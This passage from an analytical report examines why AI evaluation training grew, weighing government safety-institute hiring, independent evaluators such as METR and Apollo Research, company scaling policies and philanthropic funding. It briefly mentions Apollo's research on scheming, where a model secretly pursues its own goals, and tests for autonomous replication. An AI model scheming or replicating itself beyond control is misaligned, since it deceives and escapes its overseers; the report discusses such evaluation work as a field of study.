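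This is weaker evidence against the government explanation than it first appears, because there was little American hiring to lose. If the US institute had five to ten openings a year, the UK institute about 50 and Apollo about ten, the US share of jobs at these three employers was 8–14%. Including METR and the AI companies would make the share smaller. A sensible organiser would not drop a subject because a tenth of the jobs had disappeared. Part of the collapse was also in expectations rather than jobs, since NIST dismissed far fewer people than the press had predicted.

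Other employers and funders continued to support evaluation work. In the week that Kelly's departure became public, Open Philanthropy had a new call open for evaluation research. *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance* offered $200,000 to $5 million per grant, a higher maximum than in 2023. Later that year, Apollo Research was looking for software engineers and for someone in Washington to work with US intelligence agencies. METR said in its *February 2026 progress report* that it was "investing heavily in hiring". An American who had trained to work at NIST could have applied to any of these organisations with much the same skills.

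American officials also soon regained interest in testing. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) announced a Washington office in response to "significantly increased US government interest". It also reported that evaluations had become the second priority in Apollo's research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, because tests of today's models can't predict how the next generation will behave. An employer may therefore move away from evaluations for reasons unrelated to government jobs.

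A sharp fall in the UK institute's hiring would be a much better test, especially if companies and non-profits kept recruiting. That did not happen between 2023 and 2025. An established course might survive even after such a fall, because teaching an existing week again takes far less work than writing it.

### People from AI safety who shaped the demand

The AI safety field also influenced the institutes. People who already worked in the field helped decide what the institutes would test and whom they would hire.

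Paul Christiano advised the UK institute and then joined the US one. ARC Evals, a team at his non-profit, tested models for autonomous replication. According to the Frontier AI Taskforce, the team was one of the UK institute's first partners and worked with it on risks "just beyond the frontier" before the Bletchley summit. By February 2024, Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was listing autonomous replication among the abilities that the institute itself would test.

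ARC Evals also influenced the companies. Anthropic (2023) called its expertise "instrumental" in designing Anthropic's evaluation procedures and credited it with leading the development of the idea behind Anthropic's responsible scaling policy. A week later ARC Evals, since renamed METR, published its own outline, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). FAS's *Scaling AI Safely* noted that OpenAI's framework had a similar structure. OpenAI also listed "autonomous replication and adaptation", the term ARC Evals used, among the risks its new team would address.

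Open Philanthropy, the main funder, also disclosed that Ajeya Cotra, who led its 2023 call for benchmarks, was married to Christiano. She now works at METR. Such links make it harder to treat government, companies and philanthropy as separate sources of demand, since all three drew on the ideas of a few people. They are common in a small field and do not show that anyone acted improperly. The links have also become a political problem. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some outside evaluators had come under attack for their close ties to effective altruism.

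Training programmes also contributed to this. Oliver Sourbut, for instance, was a MATS scholar before the UK institute existed, so its hiring cannot have caused his training, though it may have affected what he later taught as a mentor. The early influence of AI safety researchers does not rule out a later effect of hiring. Once the institute had money and vacancies, it could bring many more people into a specialism that a handful had started.

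### How much each cause contributed

More capable models were almost certainly a cause, and probably the most basic one. Without them, governments and companies would have had little reason to pay for so much testing, and short courses would have had little reason to spend a week on evaluations. More capable models explain the general direction of the change but few of its details.

Among the organisations, the independent evaluators are the most likely to have started the change in training. They were doing evaluations before the UK government recruited anyone to do them, they helped to shape Anthropic's policy, and Apollo taught newcomers directly. They are less likely to have caused the change by providing jobs, because they had so few in 2024.

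Company frameworks probably contributed moderately to the change by making evaluations a regular part of model development. But no programme gave them as its reason for changing, and the programmes closest to the companies did not change the most. Philanthropic money probably also contributed moderately, mainly by paying for the programmes. Arcadia's volunteer groups relied on it, but there is no evidence that it determined what ARENA or MATS taught.

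Government hiring had a modest effect on what people learned and a larger one on who taught them. MATS and LASR Labs could bring in mentors from the UK institute only because it had hired those researchers. This effect depended on the institute's existing staff rather than its vacancies, so it is not strictly talent pull. Inspect and the contract for Inspect Evals also influenced training without anyone needing to apply for a government job. The effect of the vacancies themselves is the hardest to detect, but it was probably greater in London than in California, and probably very small for the US institute.

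Programmes did not need government hiring to take up evaluations, since MATS was already supporting such research while the UK institute was still tiny. Hiring was also not enough to make programmes take them up, at least in its first months, since ARENA's course of early 2024 still had no week on evaluations.
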